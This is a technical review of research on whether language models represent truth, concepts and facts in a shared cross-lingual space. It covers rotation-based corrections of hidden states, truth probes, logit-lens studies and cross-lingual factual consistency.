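True and false statements in another language could separate along the same direction as in English and at the same point, along the same direction but around a different average, or along a rotated direction. As the earlier two-dimensional example showed, shifting the mean corrects for a different average but not for a rotation.

Sentiment appears to have nearly the same direction in several languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares each language's sentiment direction with a multilingual one. In Gemma-3, the cosine similarities were between 0.982 and 0.997. Javanese, which has little training data, had lower similarities of 0.937 in Qwen-3 and 0.970 in Llama-3.2. If the multilingual direction was computed from the same examples as the single-language directions, that overlap would account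 for some of the similarity. Cosine similarity also ignores differences between the languages' averages, so it can't show whether their representations are arranged in the same place or shifted relative to each other.

Li and colleagues found much lower similarities between truth probes, but noise could have produced them. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) uses a check for such noise, again with sentiment directions. It splits 25 topics into random halves, estimates a direction from each half within one language, and measures the cosine similarity between the two directions. If two languages share a direction, independent noise lowers the similarity between their half-data estimates to about √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the similarities within each language. Only a similarity below this value would point to a real difference between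 the languages' directions.

### Verdicts and probes in eight languages

Ahmad and colleagues tested the rotation hypothesis in a September 2026 preprint, using a method they call RoSh, short for rotation and shift. Their dataset has 750 true and 750 false claims, each in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims come from BMLAMA-53, an existing multilingual collection of facts. The false ones name a wrong object, as in "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria".

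All 1,500 claims come from 18 sentence templates, and templates about twin cities, shared borders and official languages supply 73% of the claims. The results therefore mostly concern simple geography, although the paper describes the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopaedic facts.

The eight models have 3 to 70 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. Ahmad and colleagues prompted each model in the language of the claim to answer with only the English word TRUE or FALSE. The verdict score is the difference between the model's scores for the two words. They used half the claims for fitting and the other half for testing.

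They also trained a separate linear probe for each language on hidden states at the position where the answer would begin. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the model's verdict had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than guessing, but the probe reached 0.871. In English, the verdict scored 0.857 and the probe 0.923. The Arabic hidden states contained information about truth that hardly affected the verdict.

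### Finding the best rotation

If the Arabic hidden states are a rotated copy of the English ones, some rotation should move each Arabic claim close to its English translation. Let each row of a matrix A be the hidden state of an Arabic claim at one layer, minus the Arabic average. The same row of B is the hidden state of the English version, minus the English average. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimises

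‖AR − B‖², with RᵀR = I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The condition on R means that it preserves all lengths and angles. It allows reflections as well as rotations.

Expanding the square gives

‖AR − B‖² = ‖AR‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because R preserves lengths, ‖AR‖² equals ‖A‖². Only the last term depends on R, so the best R is the one that maximises tr(RᵀM), with M = AᵀB. The matrix M describes how each coordinate of the Arabic states varies with each coordinate of the English states.

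A singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ. Here U and V preserve lengths, and Σ has numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal, none of them negative, and zeros elsewhere. With Z = UᵀRV, the quantity to maximise becomes

tr(RᵀM) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + …

Z preserves lengths too, so each of its rows has length 1 and no entry can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when all the diagonal entries are 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives

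R = UVᵀ

For the language rotated by 90 degrees in the earlier two-dimensional example, M has rows (0, −4) and (16, 0). Its singular values are 16 and 4. Replacing both with 1 gives R, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R moves the point (−1, 2) to (2, 1), where the English version of the statement lies.

RoSh replaces a hidden state h with

h′ = (h − μ_new)R + μ_English

where the two μ vectors are the averages for the new language and for English. It changes only the hidden state where the answer is about to begin. The model's remaining layers then process h′ as usual, with their original weights.

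### Why a rotation adds no information

Subtracting the English average from h′, multiplying by Rᵀ and adding the other language's average recovers h exactly, so the two states contain the same information about truth. If the verdict improves, the later layers must be making better use of information that was already in h.

No fixed map can add information about a new claim, but some maps can remove it. A least-squares map, for example, can erase whole directions, which might improve a verdict by deleting noise. A rotation deletes nothing, but it can have the same effect on the verdict by moving noise out of directions that the later layers use and into ones they ignore. Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that their gains can't be due to removing noise is therefore too strong.

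### How much the verdicts improved

Different layers may need different rotations, so Ahmad and colleagues searched for the most useful layers in each language. They tried every second or third layer between 15% and 97% of the model's depth. At each layer, they fitted a rotation on 375 claims and measured the AUROC of the verdict on another 375. They kept the best layer and repeated the search with its correction in place until they had three layers. For Arabic in Llama-3B, they selected layers 16, 20 and 14.

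The table gives AUROC on the claims held back for testing. The columns for other languages are averages.

| Model | English verdict | English probe | Other languages, verdict | Other languages, verdict with RoSh | Other languages, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.740 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.927 | 0.704 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.838 | 0.865 | 0.928 |
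| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.878 | 0.931 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 0.911 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.931 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.935 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.942 | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.891 |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.935 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 0.910 |

The average gap between the English verdict and the others shrank from 0.046 to 0.011. Arabic in Llama-3B rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Of the 56 model-language combinations, 51 improved, and none fell by more than 0.005. Average accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Among claims that a model judged correctly in English, the share it got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

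Most of the improvement came from the two smallest models, which gained 0.089 and 0.105. The other six gained between 0.010 and 0.027. Even in small models, the method sometimes left one language's score far below the others. Arabic in Mistral-7B, for example, rose only from 0.585 to 0.674.

The average for DeepSeek appears to leave out Arabic, its weakest language, where RoSh raised AUROC only from 0.642 to 0.658. The published baseline of 0.861 matches the average of the other six languages, while the average of all seven is 0.830. With Arabic included, the overall gap is 0.050 before correction and 0.015 after, so the main result holds.

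RoSh also raised non-English accuracy on KLAR, a separate benchmark of factual questions, by an average of 5.6 points across three 8-billion-parameter models. The gain was 0.4 points for latent-space intervention, a related method, but the two methods were tested on different splits.

### Control experiments

Ahmad and colleagues also altered the hidden states in ways that should not work if their explanation is right. The table shows the average AUROC for languages other than English across all eight models. These averages are slightly lower than the previous ones, mostly because of DeepSeek's Arabic results.

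| Change to the hidden states | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| RoSh (rotation and shift) | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
| RoSh's map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Least-squares map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Random rotation and random shift | 0.653 |
| Rotation fitted to scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

Scrambling the pairs preserves each language's average and spread, but M no longer links translations of the same claim. AUROC then drops to 0.621, so the benefit depends on the pairing. An earlier method, which moved hidden states along a single language direction, failed this test in four of six models, and the researchers abandoned it.

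Random rotations are a weaker comparison because they scramble the input to the later layers, so almost any sensible map should do better. Only RoSh and its two components exceed the unmodified model's 0.820, which is a stricter standard.

Shifting alone achieves 43% of RoSh's gain and rotating alone achieves 74%. These add up to more than 100% because the two effects overlap. Shifting can change the ranking of the verdicts here because the shifted states pass through further non-linear layers. These results suggest that the languages' states differ in both average and orientation, in ways that affect what the later layers compute.

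### Weaker encoding and poorer read-out

Comparing verdicts with probes divides the gap between English and the other languages into two parts. Probes average 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, a difference of 0.026 before rounding. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this difference to weaker encoding, meaning that the hidden states contain less usable information about truth. Verdicts score lower than probes by 0.066 in English and by 0.086 in the other languages, and the extra 0.021 is due to poorer read-out. Read-out here covers everything between the probe's layer and the verdict, not just the output layer.

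A rotation can't strengthen the encoding, so RoSh can only reduce the loss between probe and verdict. It lowers that loss outside English from 0.086 to 0.051, below the loss in English. If DeepSeek's verdicts include Arabic, as its probe average does, the poorer read-out accounts for 0.024 instead of 0.021, and the two parts are nearly equal.

The extra loss between probe and verdict differs greatly between models, which the averages don't show. It is 0.087 in Llama-3B and 0.060 in Mistral-7B, but at most 0.002 in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. In those two larger models, the later layers use the available information about as well in other languages as in English, so there is little extra loss that a difference in orientation could explain.

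### Other explanations for the gain

The probes in this study are trained within each language, so their success doesn't show that the languages share a truth direction. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how an English probe performs on the other languages, or how close the rotated hidden states are to their English counterparts. Either measurement would test the proposed geometry more directly than the verdicts.

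The rotation can also capture information about truth without labels. English hidden states already separate true from false claims well, so matching Arabic claims to them shows which Arabic direction corresponds to truth. A rotation could then turn that direction onto the English one even if the two languages arranged their claims differently in every other respect. Scrambling the pairs removes both this cue and the match in meaning. A better control would pair each Arabic claim with a random English claim of the same truth value. If the verdicts still improved, the gain would not depend on a shared arrangement of individual claims.

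RoSh sometimes raises a language's score well above that of English, which is hard to explain if the method only restores the English arrangement. In Mistral-7B, Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896, while the English verdict scored 0.834. One possible reason is that the search used truth labels to choose layers, and English received no similar tuning. The search didn't use the test claims, so this doesn't invalidate the gains, but they rely on truth labels as well as unlabelled translations. Using the same layers for every language would show how much the search contributes.

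The 750 pairs also determine the rotation in at most 749 of the hidden states' 3,072 to 8,192 dimensions, and any rotation in the remaining directions fits equally well. This has little effect on the verdicts, because in the two models checked, at least 98.3% of a new hidden state's squared length lies within the span of the fitting examples. Choosing the solution closest to the identity matrix, which represents no rotation, changed their AUROC by less than 0.001 but changed the matrix a lot. In Llama-3B, the original solution was nearly as far from the identity matrix as a random rotation, and the new one was about half as far. The size of the fitted rotation therefore can't be taken as the angle between two languages.

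The answer words also stay in English, which complicates the result. A model asked a question in Arabic may be more likely to answer in Arabic, and the difference between two unlikely English words would then be a poor measure of which answer the model would give. Moving the hidden state towards English could help by making an English answer more likely. Repeating the experiment with Arabic answer words would test this.

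The translated claims are not always grammatical. In Polish, the templates leave country names in their dictionary form where the sentence requires a different ending. On mParaRel, a benchmark built with five translation systems, RoSh improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy outside English by 1.4 points on questions the model answered correctly in English. Accuracy didn't fall significantly on any system's translations, so poor translation probably doesn't account for the whole effect. All eight languages in the main experiment have plenty of text online, so the results may not apply to languages with less, such as Khmer or Amharic.

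### Why a right angle was not evidence

An earlier version of the study claimed that, outside English, the truth direction was nearly at right angles to the direction that determines the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues withdrew this after measuring the angle on a separate set of 570 claims. The angle was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English, where the verdict works well.

Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. An angle near 90 degrees therefore doesn't show whether the verdict works in a given language.

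How well the verdict separates true from false depends instead on

(u · t) / σ_u

where u is the output layer's verdict direction, t is the difference between the average true and false hidden states, and σ_u is the spread of scores within each group. Suppose that u has length 1, t has length 100, and their cosine similarity is 0.05, which is an angle of 87 degrees. The average scores then differ by 5. If the spread is 1, the verdict is almost always right, with an AUROC above 0.99. If the spread is 10, AUROC is only about 0.64.

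### Parallel axes can hide different directions

Xiao and colleagues found a single plane for eight languages, but they used truth labels from all the languages to find it. Each language could therefore still have its own truth direction, rotated from the others.

For example, suppose eight languages have truth directions of equal length, all at right angles to one another, and each language's statements vary little along the other languages' directions. The sum of the eight directions then separates true from false statements in every language, and the languages look parallel when plotted along that sum. But the sum's cosine similarity with each language's own direction is only 1/√8, or about 0.35, and a probe trained on English would perform at chance on the other languages.

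The two studies also used hidden states from different points. The plane was found at the last token of the text in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas RoSh changes the state just before a model gives its verdict. Poulis and colleagues showed in English that asking a model to judge correctness can change the truth direction. The languages' truth directions could therefore be close to parallel at the end of a statement and diverge as the model prepares its answer. The two studies do not disagree about large Qwen models, since the gap in Qwen-32B was only 0.006 before any correction.

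### Why least squares helped in one study and hurt in the other

Xiao and colleagues found that a least-squares map nearly closed the gap between probes trained in another language and probes trained in the target language. In the RoSh experiments, a similar map made the model's verdicts worse than they were with no intervention. The number of translation pairs can't explain much of this difference, because both studies had fewer pairs than dimensions. More importantly, the studies differ in what happens to the hidden state after the map is applied.

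In the study by Xiao and colleagues, a linear probe scores the result. If x is the hidden state of a Khmer question and w contains the English probe's weights, the score is

xWw = x X_new⁺ (X_probe w)

The last bracket contains the English probe's scores for the English versions of the training questions. Multiplying by X_new⁺ gives the least-squares weights for predicting those scores from the Khmer hidden states. Mapping Khmer into the English space and applying the English probe is therefore equivalent to training a new Khmer probe with the English probe's scores as labels. Such a probe can do almost as well as one trained on real labels, even if the two languages have different geometries, because the map's errors in directions orthogonal to the English probe's don't affect the score.

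In RoSh, the later layers work from the mapped state and use many directions at once. The least-squares map probably does most of its damage by stretching and shrinking directions within the span of the fitting examples. It also erases everything outside that span, but this is a small part of each state. Where the English state is hard to predict from the Arabic one, least squares tends to predict values close to the average, so the mapped states may vary less than the later layers require. RoSh also corrects three layers in sequence, so errors from one map can affect the next.

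Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found the same contrast between models trained on different languages. They fitted maps between the models' hidden states on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences. An unconstrained linear map with a shift had an average squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for a rotation. But using the mapped states to find each sentence's translation worked 88.7% of the time with the rotation and 81.4% with the unconstrained map. The rotation also did better when the receiving model had to continue processing the mapped state, so a smaller error doesn't guarantee a more usable hidden state.

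### A parallel from entailment

One sentence entails another when the second follows from the first. In *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Ramos Fernandez (2026) trained probes to classify sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or unrelated in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. The thesis reports macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the three labels and reaches 1 when every prediction is correct.

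Olmo 3 7B, a model trained almost entirely on English, scored 0.17 when it answered in Japanese, below the 0.26 it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. But a probe trained on its final-layer hidden states for Japanese scored 0.82. As with the similar gap for Arabic in Llama-3B, part of this gap may come from the model's trouble producing the required answer words.

Probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers, and worst into Japanese. Ramos Fernandez then trained each transferred probe for two more passes over examples in the new language. Many improved substantially, although their weights turned by less than four degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the original weights). This fits a shift in activations between languages better than a large rotation of the truth direction. If two languages' average activations are far apart, a slight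 change to the weights can cancel the resulting offset in the probe's scores. Correcting only for the difference in averages, while keeping the original weights, would test this explanation.

### Does a matching geometry mean a shared representation?

Separate representations can also match after a rotation. Zhou and colleagues used monolingual models with separate vocabularies, weights and training text. They took the English model's hidden states over a country's name, rotated them, and inserted them into a German model that was completing a sentence about another country's capital. In 85% of cases, the inserted states raised the probability of the first country's capital. Random vectors did so about half the time.

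Across five target languages, the rate ranged from 66% to 85%, compared with 76% to 98% when the inserted states came from the target model itself. The two models are separate networks, so they can't share a representation, but similar facts and patterns in text were enough to give them a similar geometry. A multilingual model could likewise contain a separate copy of the same geometry for each language, and a rotation would still align the copies.

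Even within one model, two languages can use the same few directions in different ways. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained a one-layer model on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. When the model was trained on addition alone, the answers in both languages occupied nearly the same subspace, but hidden states for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of only 0.015.

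Addition does not determine which number in one language corresponds to which in the other. Multiplying every number by a non-zero constant k keeps all the sums correct, because ka + kb = k(a + b), with the same wrapping. Including shifts, there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers and keep every sum correct. When the model also had to learn which of two numbers was larger, only the correct matching preserved both operations. The average similarity rose to 0.843, and probes for properties of the answers transferred much better between the languages.

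A similar ambiguity could in principle affect truth. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and this would still hold if "true" and "false" were swapped throughout one language. But "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, and that rule would fail after the swap. Learning "and" could therefore help fix the orientation of truth in a way that learning "not" can't. This is an extrapolation from arithmetic. Ordinary training text also connects the languages through shared names, loanwords and translations.

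## Is the shared space neutral between languages, or is it English?

Ahmad and colleagues improved models' verdicts by rotating other languages' hidden states towards English, but they tried no other target, so their result doesn't show whether English has a special place in these models or is one of several languages in a common space. Models seem to share much of what their middle layers represent across languages. This shared space lies closest to English in models trained mostly on English, but closest to Chinese in a model trained mostly on Chinese. Truth probes trained on English don't transfer clearly better than probes trained on other languages.

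### Reading words from the middle layers

Much of the evidence for an English-centred space comes from the logit lens, which applies the read-out to hidden states from earlier layers. The read-out normally multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Hidden states have the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can also multiply a middle-layer state by U and see which token scores highest.

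Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. Their prompts had only one obvious next word. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. They chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so they could read the probability of each version directly.

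Neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. When the 7-billion-parameter model translated "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers decoded to "flower". In the largest model, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. A fill-in-the-blank task gave the same pattern.

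The pattern also appears when models write freely. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models generate 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the decoded layers. Mandarin gives the clearest test because its words don't share spellings with English. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they rarely appeared for prepositions and articles.

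### Why the lens may favour English

A hidden state can decode as English without containing anything specific to English. Suppose hidden states have three coordinates, for language, concept and everything else. English words lie on the negative side of the language axis and Chinese words on the positive side. The row of U for "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the row for its Chinese translation is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A middle-layer state of (0, 10, 40) is neutral on the language axis, but it scores 8 for the English word and 6 for the Chinese one. The lens therefore makes the English word about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as the Chinese one, only because the English word's row has a larger concept component.

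The third coordinate accounts for most of the state's length in this example, but the lens does not use it. Real hidden states are similar. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely states in the 70-billion-parameter model line up with the rows of U, on a scale where a typical row scores 100%. The states scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end, so most of what they contain has little to do with the next word. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts "biased toward English" rather than first translating into English words.

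Tokenization may add to the bias. Only 13% of the Russian words tested, 43% of the German words and 55% of the French words were single tokens. When the model only had to repeat a word, English rose first in the other languages, but Chinese, whose test words were all single tokens, rose alongside English or even faster. The lens may therefore show English partly because English has more whole-word tokens for a concept to match.

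Schut and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They built steering vectors for 72 topic words, using ten sentences per word in each language, and added them to the hidden states while the model wrote. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the intended word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well if the space were neutral.

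However, English vectors could also work better because they are more accurate. If all languages shared one neutral direction for "animal" but the model represented English sentences with less noise, ten English sentences would give a better estimate of that direction than ten Dutch ones. The split-half check described earlier would show how much noise contributes to the difference.

### Languages that converge only partly

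Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, plotted the hidden states of 1,000 parallel questions in each of five languages in LLaMA3-8B. The languages start apart, move closer together towards the middle layers and separate again at the end. Dutch and Italian stay close to English throughout. Japanese and Korean move closer but never fully merge with the others.

Tezuka and Inoue then looked for the neurons that move hidden states into the shared region. A neuron here is a unit in the small network within each layer, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. They scored each neuron by how far its contribution alone moved hidden states towards the centre of the shared region, then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for a language, about 0.2% of the total. Translations became much harder to distinguish from unrelated sentence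 pairs, while switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that specific parts of the model bring the representations of different languages closer together, but it can't show that the shared space is centred on English. Tezuka and Inoue assumed that it was, based on earlier work, and computed its centre by averaging English hidden states with those of the other language. A centre computed from, say, Italian and Korean alone would be a fairer test of whether English is special.

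### Separating the concept from the language

The case for a neutral space starts with experiments that change the concept and the language separately. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7B on 200 pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. For each pair, they copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second at a single layer and recorded the model's output.

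Copying before layer 12 changed little, and the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese. Between layers 12 and 16 it tended to produce "limone", the Italian word for lemon, so the copied state had changed the language but not the concept. From about layer 16 it produced "libro", Italian for book. The model had settled the output language before the concept.

That order alone doesn't rule out a separate version of each concept for every language. To test for this, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's hidden states over prompts in several languages and inserted the average into a new prompt. If each language had its own incompatible version, the average should be a useless mixture, but the model translated the concept better than before. The improvement also appeared in six other models, including Aya and Qwen.

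A concept's representation can separate cleanly from language and still lie closer to English than to other languages. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, averaging over languages preserves the concept vector even if it points towards the English rows of U. Averaging also reduces noise, which may explain why translation improved. The experiment is strong evidence for a shared space but does little to show whether that space is neutral.

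Removing English from the training data is a more direct test. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another without English, on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

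To study these models they used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool from Anthropic that approximates a model's layers with many small features, few of which are active at once. If p_l is the share of a feature's activations that occur in language l, its multilingual score is

H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

A feature active in only one of the five languages scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. Whatever the share of English, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English had the same rise and fall, peaking in layers 5 and 6. So English isn't necessary for shared features, although Harrasse and colleagues note that English-dominated models may still align preferentially with it. Their four-layer models didn't show the rise and fall.

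They also traced which features influenced individual predictions, such as the word that follows a list of the four seasons. Dense groups of multilingual features appeared in the middle layers, with mostly language-specific ones before and after. As Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2025, some early features marked the output language, for instance after the quotation mark in a prompt asking for the opposite of "men". Those features didn't appear consistently in other prompts.

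The evidence for neutrality from larger models is weaker. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) switched off neurons in 20 open models to find those that matter for each of six languages. Roughly 0.3% of neurons mattered in all six, and the ratio of these shared neurons to language-specific ones grew as models became better at multilingual tests. The correlation between this ratio and test performance averaged 0.92 within model families, but several families have only three generations at a given size, so a high correlation is easy to get by chance.

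Chen and colleagues also compared how much text prediction worsened, per neuron, when they removed shared or language-specific neurons. Shared neurons became relatively more important in later generations of models, which they interpret as the emergence of thought independent of any language. An English-centred model could give the same result. If it converted every input into an English-like form, the neurons that process that form would matter in every language and would count as shared.

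### A hub near the dominant language

The semantic hub hypothesis reconciles most of these findings. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together in a shared space, whatever their language, and that the logit lens can partly decode this space into the model's dominant training language.

The first is that a sentence should lie closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the other language. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of 5,260 English–Chinese translation pairs and subtracted the average for mismatched pairs, which corrects for the fact that hidden states in the same layer can be similar regardless of meaning. Translations were more similar than mismatched pairs in all four models tested, including BLOOM, whose training text has no clearly dominant language. The difference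 was clearest in the middle layers.

The other prediction is about which language the lens shows. When Llama-3 processed 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31. When Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, processed English text, it passed through states closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM, no language dominated the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. English's position in Llama therefore seems to come from the training data, and a shared space can exist without any language that the lens can easily identify.

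Wu and colleagues also steered Llama-3 by adding the difference between its hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. The English pair changed the sentiment about as effectively as "Bueno" and "Malo" or their Chinese equivalents, usually with little loss of fluency or relevance. In sums such as "4=1+3", they used English number words to push the model towards writing 2 instead of 3. At the most effective intervention strength, the model wrote 2 and then added "+1" in more than 90% of cases, so the change also affected the rest of the calculation.

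If the space is shared, steering should succeed equally in two languages, but Schut and colleagues found an advantage for English. They steered towards particular words, while Wu and colleagues steered towards a general sentiment. The results may differ because choosing a specific word depends more on closeness to the output vocabulary.

### Facts that depend on the language of the question

*LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) challenges the idea that models handle knowledge independently of language. Kang and Kim translated factual multiple-choice questions written in Chinese, Korean and Arabic into English with Google Translate, then compared each model's accuracy on the original and translated versions. They tested Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

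| Model | Chinese original | Same questions in English | Korean original | Same questions in English | Arabic original | Same questions in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 60% | 54% | 64% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Llama | 64% | 59% | 66% | 63% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT | 58% | 53% | 70% | 62% | 80% | 75% |
| Gemini | 72% | 61% | 78% | 68% | 84% | 77% |

The original language did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply translates every question into English and answers it there. But machine translation may have distorted some questions, especially ones that depend on a local name or term. The study also measured answers, not hidden states.

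Kang and Kim also told the models to "think" in a particular language. Gemini's accuracy on the English versions of the Chinese questions rose from 61% to 64% when they told it to think in Chinese and answer in English. But only 28% of its replies were in English, so the gain could come from writing in Chinese rather than from a change in the middle layers.

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) raise a different objection. They argue against a strict division between language-specific and language-neutral layers. They ran 400,000 parallel sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens. At the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A classifier covering more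 than 200 languages also recovered language identity strongly at every depth.

Martins and Dunn's results are compatible with shared content. In the earlier two-dimensional example, every point of the shifted language lies nearer to its own average than to the English one, yet the English probe ranks all of that language's true statements above all of its false ones. Researchers could separate the two questions by subtracting each language's average and then checking whether translations lie close together. Martins and Dunn also tested one small model and averaged over all tokens, which keeps more information about individual words.

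### Why a shared space can still give different answers

Cross-lingual factual consistency is the extent to which a model gives the same answer to a factual question asked in different languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza showed in 2023 that models are often inconsistent. Their measure is based on the first token of candidate answers, so it can miss errors when the right and wrong answers share that token. For example, when asked in Chinese which continent contains Vinson Massif, BLOOM answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica", and the two names begin with the same token in Chinese.

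In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) therefore checked whole answers. They built the KLAR benchmark from 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and Ahmad and colleagues later tested their rotations on it. Wang, Adel and colleagues measured how much the facts a model gets right in one language overlap with those it gets right in another. For Llama-2-7B, the overlap was 89% between English and Spanish, 62% between English and Chinese, and 71% between Chinese and Japanese. Shared characters in names or similar training text could explain why Chinese overlapped more with Japanese than with English.

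To find where the errors arise, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through the layers. In Llama-2, the correct answer rose in rank in both English and the target language from about layer 12. Around layer 28, the English version began to fall while the target-language version kept rising. They call this last stage the language transition. When the model answered wrongly in another language, the correct answer had usually risen through the middle layers, but a wrong answer overtook it during the transition. For example, when Llama-2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

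To bypass the error-prone layers, they fitted a linear map from layer 30 of Llama-2 directly to the final hidden state, with a separate map for each language. They used only 25 correctly answered questions per type of fact. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2, and from 43.2% to 51.7% in a small BLOOM model. So some failures arise late, after the model has retrieved enough information for a better answer.

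The map removed only about 15% of all errors in each model. This figure doesn't measure the share of inconsistencies that arise late, because many of the remaining errors may concern facts that the model doesn't know in any language. But Wang and colleagues studied failures on questions the model answers correctly in English, which excludes facts it can retrieve only in another language. Average ranks can also hide questions for which the right answer never rises.

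Some evidence suggests that retrieval sometimes fails before the late move out of an English-centred space. All four models tested by Kang and Kim had lower overall accuracy in English on both the Chinese and the Korean question sets. English answers need no such move, so English should have been the safest language if the move were the only weak point. Harrasse and colleagues trace failures outside English in their own models to several stages: weak groups of shared features in the middle layers, faint language features near the output, and tokenization that keeps the early layers occupied with reassembling words. Ahmad and colleagues' distinction between weaker encoding and poorer read-out also suggests that losses occur at more than one stage.

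### Which language should make the best truth probe?

If the shared space is centred on English, English should be both the best language to train a truth probe on and the easiest one to transfer to. Suppose that every other language's truth direction is the English direction, with length 1, plus a deviation of length e at right angles to it and to the other languages' deviations. The cosine similarity is then 1/√(1 + e²) between English and any other language, but 1/(1 + e²) between two other languages. With e = 0.5, these are 0.89 and 0.80. In a neutral space, English would also have a deviation of this length from the common direction, so every pair would have a similarity of 0.80 and English would have no advantage.

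The false-premise results of Xiao and colleagues don't fit the English-centred prediction. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe trained on English averages about 82% on the other languages, while the one trained on Thai averages 85%. Transfer into English isn't especially easy either. When tested on English, probes trained on other languages score about 6 points below the English probe, and this gap is tied with those for Chinese and Thai as the largest. Kyriakou and colleagues found that probes trained on French lose about as much as probes trained on English when tested on the other four languages.

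Neither study used ordinary true and false statements for this comparison, and noise could hide a small advantage for English. An advantage would also be ambiguous, because English probes could do better either because the shared space is English or because the model represents English more clearly within a neutral space. Either explanation could account for the grammar study in which English probes transferred best.

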